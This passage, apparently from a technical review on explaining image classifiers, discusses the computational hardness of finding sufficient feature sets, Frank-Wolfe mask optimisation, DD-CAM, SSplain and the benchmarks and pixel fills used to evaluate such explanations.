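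The proof translates a known NP^PP-complete problem, E-Maj-Sat, into a search for relevant features. The task in E-Maj-Sat is to choose values for the first k variables of a logical formula so that more than half of the possible values of the remaining variables make it true. The relevance problem only allows a choice of which given values to keep, so the proof gives each of the k variables a partner and sets the original to 0 and the partner to 1 in the input. Keeping the original then stands for choosing 0, and keeping the partner stands for choosing 1. Whenever an original and its partner disagree, an extra random bit decides the result. Those cases split evenly between true and false, so the majority depends only on the cases in which the two agree.

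The proof then moves the threshold from one half to δ by adding a subformula that is true with a suitable probability. To stop the set from including variables outside the permitted group, it pairs each permitted feature with a dummy feature and adds a clause that is certain to hold only if the set contains one of the two. A set that satisfies all these clauses has no room for other variables. The proof also replaces each variable outside the group with a combination of three new ones, which stays random even if the set includes two of them.

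### Approximate answers are hard too

Checking a set becomes easy if borderline cases don't matter. Wäldchen and colleagues consider a version of the problem in which the checker only has to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall below δ − γ. Sampling 2 ln 3/γ² random fills, rounded up, gives the right answer with probability at least two thirds. For γ = 0.1, this takes 220 runs of the classifier, and more runs make errors less likely.

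Finding a small set remains hard even with this relaxation. Keeping all d features is always sufficient, and gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest possible one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α above 0. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, a factor of d^0.9 would allow a set up to about 400 times as large as necessary. However, the theorem concerns growth as d increases, and sets no limit for images of one particular size.

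The proof builds a classifier whose smallest relevant set is either small or very large. It starts from an arbitrary logical formula and represents each variable by several features, all equal to 1 in the input. A variable counts as 1 only if all its features are 1, so leaving them random almost always makes it 0. If some assignment makes the formula true, keeping the features of the variables it sets to 1 is enough to preserve the output. If no assignment does, preserving the output requires keeping nearly all of a separate, much larger block of features. An algorithm that could estimate the smallest size even roughly would therefore solve SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula can be true.

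Wäldchen and colleagues contrast this with Shapley values, which divide a classifier's score among its features by averaging each feature's contribution over all coalitions. Shapley values are also hard to compute exactly in general, but efficient approximations exist in some cases.

The results carry over to neural networks because a network can compute logical formulas. For example, with inputs of 0 and 1, a ReLU applied to x₁ + x₂ − 1 returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. *Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard* (Macdonald, 2020) considers the function that gives the best available trade-off between set size and change in the score. For neural networks, approximating this function to within any non-trivial factor is NP-hard, even at a single point. Therefore, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can be proven to find small relevant sets whenever they exist.

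These are worst-case results. The classifiers in the proofs are artificial, and Wäldchen and colleagues stress that people routinely solve other NP-hard problems in practice. A network trained on photographs may be much easier to explain than one that encodes a logic puzzle, but proving a guarantee for it would require stating which property of trained networks makes the search easier.

### What a small Frank-Wolfe gap certifies

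The fractional masks of Macdonald and colleagues turn the search over sets into the minimisation of a non-convex function. Lacoste-Julien proved that the smallest Frank-Wolfe gap encountered in t steps is at most

max{2h₀, C}/√(t+1)

Here h₀ is the starting value minus the global minimum, and C is an upper bound on the curvature, which measures how far the function can rise above its linear approximation.

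The proof adds up the reductions in the function from each step. At a mask with gap g, a step lowers the function by at least g²/(2C) if g is at most C. The total reduction cannot exceed h₀, so the gap can't stay large indefinitely. With h₀ = 0.5 and C = 1, a gap of 0.1 guarantees a reduction of at least 0.005 per step, so 100 such steps would reach the maximum total reduction of 0.5.

Shrinking the guaranteed gap by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many steps. With the same constants, the bound after 2,000 steps is about 0.022, and reaching the threshold of 10⁻⁷ could take about 10¹⁴ steps. The algorithm may do far better on a particular image, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* proves the same order of convergence for a fixed step size and describes it as optimal. *Linearly Convergent Frank-Wolfe with Backtracking Line-Search* (2018) extends it to away-step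 versions, again guaranteeing convergence only to a stationary point. Projected gradient methods have a similar rate, on slightly different measures of progress, so this theory gives no reason to prefer Frank-Wolfe.

A gap of exactly zero means that the mask is stationary, so to a first approximation no permitted move would lower the distortion. *Conditional Gradient Methods* points out that this is true at every local minimum, good or poor. Lacoste-Julien adds that if the mask lies in a convex region where the distortion is convex, the gap limits how much lower the distortion could be anywhere in that region. This bound could rule out a much better mask nearby, but not one that keeps entirely different features.

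The theorem does not fully cover the saliency search. It assumes a continuously differentiable function with limited curvature, but a ReLU has a kink at zero. Averaging over Gaussian fills smooths the kink, but less so as the mask keeps more pixels whole and the variance of the fill shrinks. Lacoste-Julien's proof also requires either the best step size along each line or one calculated from the gap and C. Macdonald and colleagues used neither, so his bound does not apply directly to their runs. Their algorithm also minimises an approximation of the distortion, computed by assumed density filtering, and a stationary point of the approximation may not be a stationary point of the true distortion.

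The bound also applies to the smallest gap found so far, whereas their algorithm returns the last mask. Their monotone step rule ensures that the last mask has the lowest approximate distortion of the run, but an earlier mask may have had a smaller gap.

### When the MNIST searches stopped

The high-rate MNIST searches that ran into the 2,000-step limit did not reach the threshold of 10⁻⁷, so their masks are not certified even as near-stationary. Macdonald and colleagues attribute this to a deliberately conservative threshold, and the k = 150 masks that looked finished after 50 steps support this explanation.

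That comparison used one image, a handwritten six, and relied on visual inspection. A mask may look unchanged because it has reached a stationary point or because the steps have become too small to alter it visibly. Reporting the gap at steps 50 and 2,000 would help distinguish these cases. Macdonald and colleagues published no comparable step counts for the STL-10 photographs, although each has 192 times as many features as an MNIST digit.

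On MNIST, Frank-Wolfe and projected gradient descent produced similar masks, which is some indirect evidence that both settled near the same solution. Their masks differed more on STL-10, so at least one method had probably stopped early or reached a poorer stationary point.

### Sets from which nothing can be removed

A firmer guarantee is possible if the search only has to find a 1-minimal set, meaning one that preserves the prediction but stops doing so if any single member is removed. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) finds such sets with delta debugging, a technique programmers use to reduce a crashing input to the parts that cause the crash.

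DD-CAM selects units inside the network rather than pixels. In a convolutional network, these units are feature maps, the grids of activations that the last convolutional layer produces. In a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches, they are patch tokens, the vectors that represent those patches at the input to the final block. The method sets all other units to zero and checks whether the top class stays the same.

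Suppose there are eight units and the prediction needs units 2 and 4. The search splits the units into halves and discards units 5 to 8. It can't discard either half of the remaining four, so it tests those units one by one and removes unit 1. After trying larger groups again, it removes unit 3. Removing either of the last two units changes the prediction, so the search stops.

For M units, this takes on the order of M log M tests in favourable cases and M² in the worst case. Working on internal units keeps the guarantee practical, because M² is about 38,000 for the 196 patch tokens of the transformers that Khadka and colleagues tested, compared with about 23 billion for the 150,528 features of an STL-10 photograph.

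A 1-minimal set need not be the smallest, nor the only one. If unit 1 is sufficient alone and units 2 and 3 are sufficient together, the search may discard unit 1 first and return the pair. Each member of the pair is necessary only while the units outside the pair stay off. Khadka and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call the necessity local.

For networks that add up the contributions of their feature maps, Khadka and colleagues use a faster version that tests each unit once. They claim the same guarantee for it, but the guarantee does not always hold. Suppose three units contribute 1, −1 and 2 to the predicted class's lead over its rival, and a constant term subtracts 1.5, which leaves a lead of 0.5. Removing the first unit would change the lead to −0.5, so the search keeps it. The search then discards the second unit, which raises the lead to 1.5, and keeps the third because the first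 alone would give −0.5. But the third unit alone gives a lead of 0.5, so the first is no longer needed. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would restore the guarantee.

The guarantee also applies to the units, not to the heatmap that a user sees. DD-CAM weights the selected units, adds them up and enlarges the result to the image's size, which can blur the location of the evidence. When Khadka and colleagues used these heatmaps to mask the input images, confidence fell by about 14 percent on average on the networks with additive outputs, slightly less than with the best competing method. In transformers, the search always keeps the class token, a separate vector that has already gathered information from the whole image, so the selected patches are sufficient only together with it.

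### Fixed, random and worst-case fills

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three kinds of sufficient feature set by what may replace the features outside the set. A baseline sufficient set preserves the predicted class when those features are replaced with one fixed set of values. A probabilistic one preserves it with at least a chosen probability when the replacement values are random. A robust one preserves it for every replacement within a stated distance of the original input.

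The classifier from the hardness proofs outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1 or if feature 3 is 0. The input is again (1, 1, 1), and the smallest set is different for each type. The last column shows how hard it is to find the smallest set in a ReLU network, as Bassan and colleagues prove.

| Type of sufficiency | Fill in the example | Smallest set in the example | Difficulty for ReLU networks |
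|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All zeros | Empty set | NP-complete |
| Probabilistic | Coin flips, output preserved with probability 0.7 | Feature 1 or feature 2 | NP^PP-hard |
| Robust | Every combination of zeros and ones | Features 1 and 2 | Σ₂^P-complete |

The empty set is sufficient for the zero fill because setting feature 3 to 0 already produces the output 1. Σ₂^P, another class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP, arises here because a candidate set has to be sufficient for every possible fill. Bassan and colleagues prove these results for both continuous and discrete inputs, and also prove that approximating the smallest size well is intractable for all three types.

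A robust set gives the strongest assurance because it also covers every fixed or random fill within the stated distance. It guarantees nothing outside that distance. If the distance is too small for any permitted change to alter the prediction, even the empty set is robust.

Bassan and colleagues train a network to output a sufficient set together with its prediction, which avoids a separate search for each image. The training penalises wrong predictions, large sets, and sets that fail to preserve the prediction when the network processes the masked input. For robust sufficiency, it uses an adversarial attack to look for fills that change the prediction. The attack can miss such fills, so training encourages robustness but does not guarantee it. Because the method trains a new network, it cannot explain a classifier that is already deployed.

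Merlin-Arthur classifiers, named after a type of interactive proof in complexity theory, are also trained together with their explanations. A cooperative selector, Merlin, shows the classifier, Arthur, a few features to convince him of the correct class. Without an adversary, the two could develop a code. If every photograph contains both sky and grass, Merlin could send sky to mean "bear" and grass to mean "wolf", although neither indicates which animal is present. An adversarial selector, Morgana, defeats this code by sending sky from a photograph of a wolf, which leads Arthur to answer "bear". If Merlin usually convinces Arthur and Morgana rarely fools him, the selected features must carry information about the class.

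This guarantee assumes that Morgana is strong enough, relative to Merlin, to find the misleading features that exist, and that features are not correlated too unevenly between the classes. It covers how features relate to classes in the data, so it does not identify which features an ordinary classifier used.

### Even the best mask depends on the fill and the output

Even if someone could compute the global minimum of D exactly for any network, the mask would be optimal only for the fill that D averages over. In the table's example, keeping nothing works perfectly when zeros replace the removed features, but fails with probability 0.375 when coin flips replace them. A better optimiser doesn't help with choosing an appropriate fill, because the user makes that choice before the optimisation begins.

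The mask would also be optimal only for the chosen output. Macdonald et al. preserve the predicted class's pre-softmax score and ignore the scores of the other classes. If "monkey" scores 5 and "dog" scores 3 on the original image, a fill that leaves "monkey" at 5 and raises "dog" to 6 causes no distortion, although the classifier now predicts "dog". Khadka et al. and Bassan et al. preserve the top class instead, so this mask would fail their criteria. But a mask that cut the classifier's confidence in "monkey" from 95 to 40 percent would meet them, as long as no other class scored higher.

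## Benchmark results for masks found with constrained solvers

The evidence for the method comes from experiments, because theory does not show how good a Frank-Wolfe mask is on a real image. Macdonald and colleagues released their experiments in a 2021 preprint and presented them at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2022. They compared their masks with the results of seven heatmap methods and of their own penalised method from 2019.

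### The relevance ordering test

The methods produce scores on different scales, so comparing the scores cannot show which heatmap is better. For example, conference slides by Macdonald and colleagues show one method's heatmap with scores of 0.75 and 0.15 at two marked places, and another method's with scores of 0.35 and 0.00. The relevance ordering test therefore ignores the size of the scores and uses only the order in which they rank the features.

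Macdonald and colleagues adapted the test in 2019 from an earlier procedure. They sort the features by score, break ties at random, and start from a completely random input. They then restore the original values of the highest-ranked features, a larger share each time, and record the squared change in the class score. They average this over many random inputs and plot the resulting distortion against the share of features kept. Every curve ends at 0 because the whole original input has been restored by then. A better ordering makes the curve fall sooner.

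A classifier with three features shows how the curve depends on the ordering. Let its score be 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃. Every feature of the input is 1, so the original score is 1, and the fill is 0. With the ordering 1, 2, 3, the distortion is 0.16 with one feature kept and 0.01 with two. With the ordering 3, 2, 1, the distortion is 0.81 with one feature kept and 0.36 with two.

Some heatmap methods also give negative scores, which mark evidence against the predicted class. Ranking features from highest to lowest score puts those features last, so the test restores them only after the features with no relevance.

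### The two classifiers and the test images

The MNIST classifier has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and it classifies 99 percent of the test digits correctly. For the STL-10 photographs, Macdonald and colleagues used VGG-16, an image network already trained on ImageNet. They retrained it on STL-10 in three stages of 500 passes through the data, and it reached 93.5 percent accuracy.

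The experiment uses a VGG-16 network modified to suit the method. Before the third stage, its max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small neighbourhood, were replaced with layers that take the average. Averaging is linear, so the formulas that carry means and variances through the network apply to it directly, while taking a maximum would need a further approximation.

The test uses 50 images per dataset, five from each class. It draws 512 random inputs per MNIST digit and 64 per STL-10 photograph, which is probably enough. If the squared change has a standard deviation of 0.3 across random inputs, using 64 inputs gives a standard error of about 0.04 for one photograph, and averaging over 50 photographs reduces this to about 0.005.

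The number of images limits precision more. If the average distortion also varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the height of a curve is uncertain by about 0.04 as an estimate for all such photographs. Comparisons between methods can be more precise because every method ranks the pixels of the same images.

### What the curves show

In 2019, the penalised method's distortion curve already fell fastest on MNIST. On STL-10, its distortion fell fastest while few pixels were kept, but other methods had lower distortion at some higher rates. Macdonald and colleagues expected this, because their method produces sparse masks and they had not designed it for high rates.

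The 2021 experiments added the multi-rate masks, which average masks of several sizes, and the optimised orderings. Both performed better than the penalised method and all seven heatmap methods. Macdonald and colleagues tested the multi-rate masks on both datasets but the orderings only on MNIST, because the ordering problem is too large for STL-10. They present the results as curves, without summary scores that would give the advantage as a single number. They also include no random ordering, which would show how much of each curve's fall comes simply from keeping more pixels.

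A mask optimised for keeping k features does well only when the number kept is close to k. In the three-feature classifier, for example, the best mask for k = 2 is (1, 1, 0), with a distortion of 0.01. This mask ranks the first two features equally, so a test that keeps only one feature picks between them at random. The distortion is then either 0.16, the best possible for one feature, or 0.49, which averages to 0.325. The best mask for k = 1 is (1, 0, 0), and averaging the two masks gives (1, 0.5, 0), which puts all three features in the right order.

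### Where the improvement comes from

The Frank-Wolfe masks differ from ordinary heatmaps in three ways: the method searches for masks with low distortion, uses a set of size limits instead of one penalty, and optimises with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm.

The 2019 experiment gives the best evidence about the first change, because it compares heatmaps with a mask search that uses neither size limits nor Frank-Wolfe. None of its seven heatmap methods searches for the mask with the lowest distortion. Sensitivity takes the gradient of the class score, and SmoothGrad averages such gradients over noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop, LRP-α-β and Deep Taylor send a signal backwards through the network under modified rules. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses to altered copies of the input.

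A gradient would lose this test because the test measures how well the kept feature preserves the score, while the gradient correctly identifies the feature to which the score is most sensitive. If the input to the three-feature classifier is changed to (0.1, 1, 1), the features contribute 0.06, 0.3 and 0.1 to a score of 0.46. The gradient still ranks feature 1 first because it has the largest weight. Keeping only that feature gives a distortion of 0.16, while keeping only feature 2 gives about 0.026.

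The gain from size limits is harder to isolate. The penalised method produces a single mask for one value of λ, while the multi-rate method combines masks of many sizes. On STL-10, the penalised mask resembled a constrained mask limited to 1.3 percent of the features, but the multi-rate average includes masks of up to 33 percent. The penalised mask therefore gives little information about the order of features beyond the first few percent, so the multi-rate mask should have a lower curve with any reasonable solver.

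A closer comparison would average penalised masks over several values of λ. The published curves do not include this comparison, so they cannot show whether the constraint improved the masks or combining several sizes was enough.

The third change has the cleanest test because Macdonald and colleagues also computed multi-rate masks with projected gradient descent. On MNIST, the Frank-Wolfe masks were only slightly better. On STL-10, they had lower distortion when up to about 40 percent of the features were kept, and comparable distortion above that.

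The boundary may fall there because the largest masks in the average were limited to 33 percent of the features, so neither solver did much to optimise the order of the remaining pixels. The advantage below 40 percent is more relevant to the choice of solver than the tie above it, because it covers the sizes for which the masks were optimised.

The comparison doesn't show why Frank-Wolfe did better on STL-10. Frank-Wolfe's steps towards corners of the constraint set may suit the problem, or projected gradient descent may have needed different step sizes or more time. One classifier and 50 photographs are also too few to establish that the advantage would hold for other networks.

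### The masks optimise what the test measures

The relevance ordering test measures distortion at every size, and the new methods minimise distortion. Their objectives overlap with the test to different degrees:

| Method | What it minimises | Overlap with the test curve |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ordering | Average distortion over all sizes | The whole curve |
| Multi-rate mask | Distortion at several chosen sizes | Several points |
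| Single-rate mask | Distortion at one chosen size | One point |
| Penalised mask | Distortion plus weighted size | One trade-off |
| The seven heatmap methods | No distortion objective | None |

Macdonald and colleagues state that the ordering variant directly optimises the curve that the test measures. In the three-feature example, the average of the distortions at sizes 1 and 2 is the average height of the curve between its two ends, so an ordering that minimises this average well must also do well on the test.

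The test compares Frank-Wolfe and projected gradient descent fairly despite the overlap, because both minimise the same function under the same limits. It is less fair to heatmap methods that were not designed to minimise distortion. When such a method loses, its heatmap is poor at identifying sufficient pixels, but it may still show sensitivity accurately.

However, the test differs from the optimisation in two ways. It draws actual random fills, and it keeps or replaces each feature completely, whereas the search allows fractional mask values. A mask that achieved low distortion only by mixing a little noise into every pixel would do badly on the test.

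The test probably uses the same Gaussian noise as the search. The 2019 paper specifies only "a completely random signal" for the test, without naming its distribution, but Macdonald and colleagues describe the test as an approximate evaluation of the rate-distortion function, which they define with the same random fill as the search. If the noise does match, the test measures how well each method performs under conditions that only the new masks were optimised for.

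The README for the published code, reproduced on the Ecosyste.ms index page *fw-rde*, describes one script for computing masks and two for computing orderings, but mentions none for running the relevance ordering test.

### A definition of relevance and a test of it

Macdonald and colleagues have a reasonable defence against the charge of circularity. They began their 2019 paper by objecting that nobody had formally defined what makes a feature relevant, and that researchers mostly judged heatmaps by whether they matched human intuition. They then supplied a definition based on the expected change in the score. Anyone who accepts this definition should want low distortion and a test that measures it, so on this view the overlap between objective and test is no reason for suspicion.

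The defence works as long as "relevant" keeps its defined meaning. Macdonald and colleagues conclude from the fast-falling MNIST curve that their method correctly identified the most relevant components, and under the definition this follows. The curve cannot support the further conclusion that the network relied on those components, because it measures only relevance as defined. For example, the classifier that accepts either a bear or snow has two equally good curves, one for an ordering that starts with the bear and one for an ordering that starts with the snow.

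The 2019 paper also contains some evidence that does not depend on the definition. For a handwritten six, the masks highlighted an area at the top of the digit that distinguishes it from a zero or an eight. This makes the explanation more plausible, but it relies on a person's judgement of which strokes ought to matter, and the definition was supposed to improve on that kind of evaluation.

### When an explanation can be optimised for its own metric

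The same problem arises for explanations of text classifiers. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that an explanation metric usually depends only on the model, the input and the explanation, so a computer can search for the explanation with the best score. They ask why, if the score measures quality, researchers invent an explanation method from some general idea of importance before checking its score.

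One of their examples uses the occlusion method, which needs no search. It removes each word in turn and takes the change in the prediction as that word's importance. One metric measures how well the ranking of a list of importances matches the ranking of the changes caused by removing single words. Occlusion always gets a perfect score of 1 on this metric because its importances are those changes. But the metric is misleading for a film review that praises the film with three synonyms, since removing any one of them may not change the prediction.

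Zhou and Shah focus on two widely used metrics that keep or remove several words at once. Sufficiency starts with an empty text and adds words in order of importance. It measures how far the predicted probability remains from the original, averaged over all steps, and lower is better. It closely resembles the relevance ordering test, but deletes the other words instead of randomising them and does not square the differences. Comprehensiveness removes the most important words first and averages the fall in the predicted probability, and higher is better. Zhou and Shah combine the two by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness.

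Zhou and Shah's experiment uses RoBERTa, a language model trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. The sentences average 19 words, which can be put in about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orders, too many to try, so they use beam search. It tries every word as the most important, keeps the best 100 partial orders, extends each with every remaining word, keeps the best 100 again, and repeats this until the orders are complete. For a 19-word sentence, the search examines fewer than 16,000 partial orders.

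| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |

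Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the actual one. Beam search optimised only the difference between the two metrics, but it also had the best score on each. On sufficiency, nearly all the methods already score far better than a random order, and beam search reduces the remaining gap from 0.033 to 0.020.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it, so a high score from a direct search may be misleading. Zhou and Shah suggest that the explanation could do badly on closely related metrics, exploit quirks of the model as an adversarial attack does, or fail on tests where researchers know which features the model should be using. They report that their experiments largely dispel these worries, since the search also did well on average on other metrics, showed no strong sign of exploiting the model, and was competitive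 on those tests.

This is encouraging for mask optimisation because it shows that direct optimisation need not spoil an explanation, but the evidence comes from one sentiment classifier and short sentences. A search over 19 words has far fewer ways to exploit a model than a search over the 150,528 features of an STL-10 photograph, where the mask can also take fractional values. Fong and Vedaldi had to make their masks smooth for this reason, but the Frank-Wolfe masks have no smoothness requirement.

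An explanation method can also score well on some metrics without optimisation, by encoding the prediction in its choice of words. Suppose a benchmark trains a second classifier to recover the original prediction from the selected words alone. An explanation method could select the first word of every positive sentence and the last word of every negative one. The second classifier could learn this code and recover the predictions, although the selected words explain nothing. The relevance ordering test is less vulnerable to such codes because it runs the original classifier, which has had no chance to learn them.

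Zhou and Shah go further and argue that definitions and evaluations are interchangeable. Every metric defines an explanation method, the one that maximises it, and every explanation method defines a metric on which it scores best, such as closeness to its own output. For example, a gradient heatmap would come first on a test that made tiny changes to single pixels. Winning a benchmark is therefore informative only if there is an independent reason to care about what the benchmark measures. Zhou and Shah suggest judging explanations by how useful they prove in later tasks.

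The definition of relevance gives the Frank-Wolfe masks' scores a practical meaning. Someone who needs a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's output stable under random noise should prefer these masks to the seven heatmaps. It remains unknown whether the same pixels show how the classifier reached its decision.

### SSplain: a different solver and an added smoothness term

SSplain, the sparse and smooth mask method for retinopathy of prematurity, sets removed pixels to 0 and minimises

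l(f(X⊙M), y) + λν(M)

where X is the image, M the mask, f the classifier and l a loss that is small when the classifier gives the label y a high probability. The term ν adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, so scattered pixels cost more than a connected patch. Besides the constraints on sparsity and mask values, another one excludes black pixels from the mask. The images show only the blood vessels on a black background, so this confines the mask to the vessels.

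*SSplain* considers two size limits. One restricts the sum of the mask values, as Macdonald and colleagues do, and the other restricts the number of pixels whose value is above 0. The masks that meet the second limit do not form a convex set. With a limit of two pixels, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are both allowed, but their midpoint has four non-zero values, so it is not allowed. A Frank-Wolfe step between the two could therefore break the limit.

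SSplain instead uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem with several constraints into easier parts. It works with three copies of the mask. Gradient descent adjusts the first copy to reduce the loss and the roughness. The second copy keeps only the largest values, up to the size limit, and the third cuts off everything below 0 or above 1. For example, if the first copy is (0.9, 0.6, −0.1, 1.2) and the limit is two pixels, the second copy becomes (0.9, 0, 0, 1.2) and the third (0.9, 0.6, 0, 1). This example leaves out a running record of past differences between the copies, which the method adds before each adjustment. In the next round, a penalty pulls the first copy towards the other two. The method returns the first copy after 50 rounds. Unlike a Frank-Wolfe mask, this copy satisfies the limits only as closely as it matches the other two.

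The main experiment compares SSplain with nine other methods for explaining a classifier, using 100 test images. The classifier has a balanced accuracy of 91 percent, averaged over the three diagnostic classes. The insertion test adds the highest-ranked pixels first, and accuracy should rise quickly. The deletion test removes them first, and accuracy should fall quickly. SSplain had the best curves on both tests. It also had the best curves on MNIST, for a different digit classifier from that of Macdonald and colleagues.

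On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, SSplain was best at insertion, but two simpler methods beat it at deletion. These were Occlusion and Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and both did much worse than SSplain at insertion. The objective explains part of this pattern, because SSplain minimises the loss on an image that contains only the selected pixels, and the insertion test also uses such an image. SSplain's good deletion results on the other two datasets are stronger evidence for its masks, since the objective does not include deletion.

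The black background also gives SSplain an advantage in these tests. Replacing a black pixel with 0 changes nothing, so a method that ranks background pixels highly wastes places in its ordering. Several of the competing methods did this, but SSplain can't because its constraint excludes the background. To check how much depends on the constraint, *Supplementary Material for "SSplain"* removes it and compares SSplain with the extremal perturbations of Fong and colleagues. SSplain's masks still covered the vessels, while extremal perturbations marked background pixels, but this comparison relies on example images and gives no scores.

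The settings of the competing methods matter too. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a linear model, each used 200 altered copies per image. If they treat every pixel as a separate feature, 200 responses are far too few to determine even the 784 weights for an MNIST digit. Occlusion and extremal perturbations took about 115 and 222 seconds per retinal image, compared with 30 for SSplain, so a lack of computing time does not explain their lower scores.

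### Tighter limits lowered SSplain's scores

SSplain normally limits the mask to half of the non-black pixels in a retinal image. The supplementary material also reports results for limits of 75, 25, 12.5 and 10 percent. Every limit below 50 percent gave worse results, with lower accuracy at insertion and higher accuracy at deletion.

One likely reason for the lower scores under a tight limit is the same as for Frank-Wolfe masks optimised for a single size. A tight limit gives most pixels a value at or near 0, so their order is arbitrary, but the test still adds or removes all of them. A tight limit may also make the search harder, because the method discards many pixels before finding which ones work together. If the first reason is correct, the lower scores are evidence against using a very sparse mask as a complete ranking, but say less about how well it works as a short list. Comparing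 the curves only up to each mask's own size would separate its performance as a short list from its performance as a ranking.

The starting point also affected the scores, as it can in the Frank-Wolfe search. SSplain normally starts with mask values proportional to pixel brightness. Starting every vessel pixel at 1 gave worse results on all measures, even with 400 rounds instead of 50.

SSplain performed better with both the size limit and the smoothness term than with only one of them. None of the comparisons replaces ADMM with Frank-Wolfe or projected gradient descent on the same objective, so SSplain's good results are stronger evidence for its formulation than for its solver.

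SSplain explains the true label of each image instead of the classifier's prediction. When the classifier is wrong, the mask therefore shows which pixels would support the correct diagnosis. The supplementary material repeats the accuracy tests with the predicted class as the target, and SSplain again does best on the retinal images and MNIST.

### Evidence from other research groups

The 2019 and 2021 experiments share a lead author and use the same two datasets and the same test, so an independent comparison would help to show whether the Frank-Wolfe results hold for other classifiers and with other researchers' settings. SSplain's experiments could have provided one, since they use an MNIST classifier and address a closely related problem, but the nine competing methods do not include a rate-distortion method.

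Macdonald and colleagues published their code with the exact versions of the software packages they used, which makes the experiments easier to repeat. Ecosyste.ms records four stars for the code, no public forks, and two questions from a single user. These counts are a poor measure of use because anyone can download the code without being counted, but they contain no sign of an active group of outside users.

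## Results when removed pixels are filled in differently

Both the relevance ordering test and the search that produces the Frank-Wolfe masks fill removed pixels with noise. A photograph with noise covering 90 percent of its pixels looks unlike the images in ImageNet, so the classifier's training gives no reason to expect a sensible score for it. When the score drops, the mask may have left out important evidence, or the noise may have disrupted the classifier.

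### Noise can create evidence and inpainting can restore it

Filling removed pixels with noise can also raise a score for the wrong reason. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a completely black image in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. If a mask keeps a cat-shaped area of black pixels and noise replaces the rest, the result is a black cat on a noisy background. A classifier can detect this cat although the original image contained none.

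An inpainting model, a network trained to complete images with plausible content, would avoid this by painting the area around the black pixels black as well, so the cat would disappear. But an inpainting model has also learned which things tend to appear together. In a second illustration by Wäldchen and colleagues, a faulty classifier recognises ships by the water around them. The mask keeps the ship, and the inpainting model fills the water back in because all the ships in its training images are on water. The classifier then outputs "ship", so the ship's pixels appear sufficient even though the classifier does not use them.

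Suppose this classifier scores an image 1 if it contains water and 0 if it doesn't, and the inpainting model draws water in 95 of 100 fills. The mask that keeps only the ship then has a distortion of 0.05. With a noise fill, which contains no water, the same mask has a distortion of 1.

The opposite mistake is also possible. For example, a classifier might recognise boats by their hulls and ignore water. If a mask keeps only the water and the inpainting model fills in a boat, the classifier still predicts "boat". The mask then has low distortion, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on water.

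Wäldchen and colleagues point out that inpainting is least reliable where an explanation is needed most. If the classifier and the inpainting model were trained on the same photographs, they probably share biases. For example, if most photographs of horses carry a tag naming the image's source, the inpainting model may add a tag whenever a horse is visible. A classifier that relies only on the tag would then appear to recognise horses.

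### The case for noise

Macdonald and colleagues deliberately chose Gaussian noise over other fills. In their 2021 paper, they write that fills adapted more closely to the data can even make it harder to uncover a classifier's reasoning, citing Janzing and colleagues (2020).

In the ship example, independent noise fills the removed pixels without regard to the kept ones. This breaks the link between ships and water, so the score for the ship's pixels reflects only their own effect on the classifier. An inpainting model preserves the link, so the score also reflects the effect of whatever the model can predict from the ship's pixels, such as water.

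Gaussian noise also suits the Frank-Wolfe search because the search estimates distortion with assumed density filtering, which needs only the mean and variance of each filled pixel. With an inpainting model, the search would have to generate sample images and run the classifier on each.

### The case for realistic content

Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, argue against filling removed pixels with noise or constant colours, because the masked input may lie so far from the training data that the model never developed an adequate decision boundary there. A change in the score is then weak evidence about the original decision.

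Their method keeps the distortion objective but replaces the noise with the output of an inpainting network G:

z = x⊙s + G(x, s, n)⊙(1−s)

Here x is the input, s is the mask, and n is a random input that makes G produce a different completion each time. During training, a second network learns to distinguish completed inputs from real ones, and G learns to produce completions that this network classifies as real. The approach comes from work on images by Chang and colleagues, which Heiß and colleagues extended to sound and radio signals.

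In the sound experiment, a classifier identifies instruments from short recordings of single notes, and the mask selects which frequencies to keep. It kept frequencies between 30 and 60 hertz for one guitar note and between 100 and 230 hertz for one bass note. The masks also kept some frequencies that were almost silent in the recording, which Heiß and colleagues interpret as a sign that the classifier checks whether those frequencies are missing. Filling with zeros would hardly have changed these frequencies, so a search using that fill would have been unlikely to keep them.

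The inpainting network did not fully converge in training, but Heiß and colleagues judged its output satisfactory. They did not compare masks found using inpainting with masks found using noise, so the experiment shows that the method works on audio but not that inpainting makes the masks more faithful.

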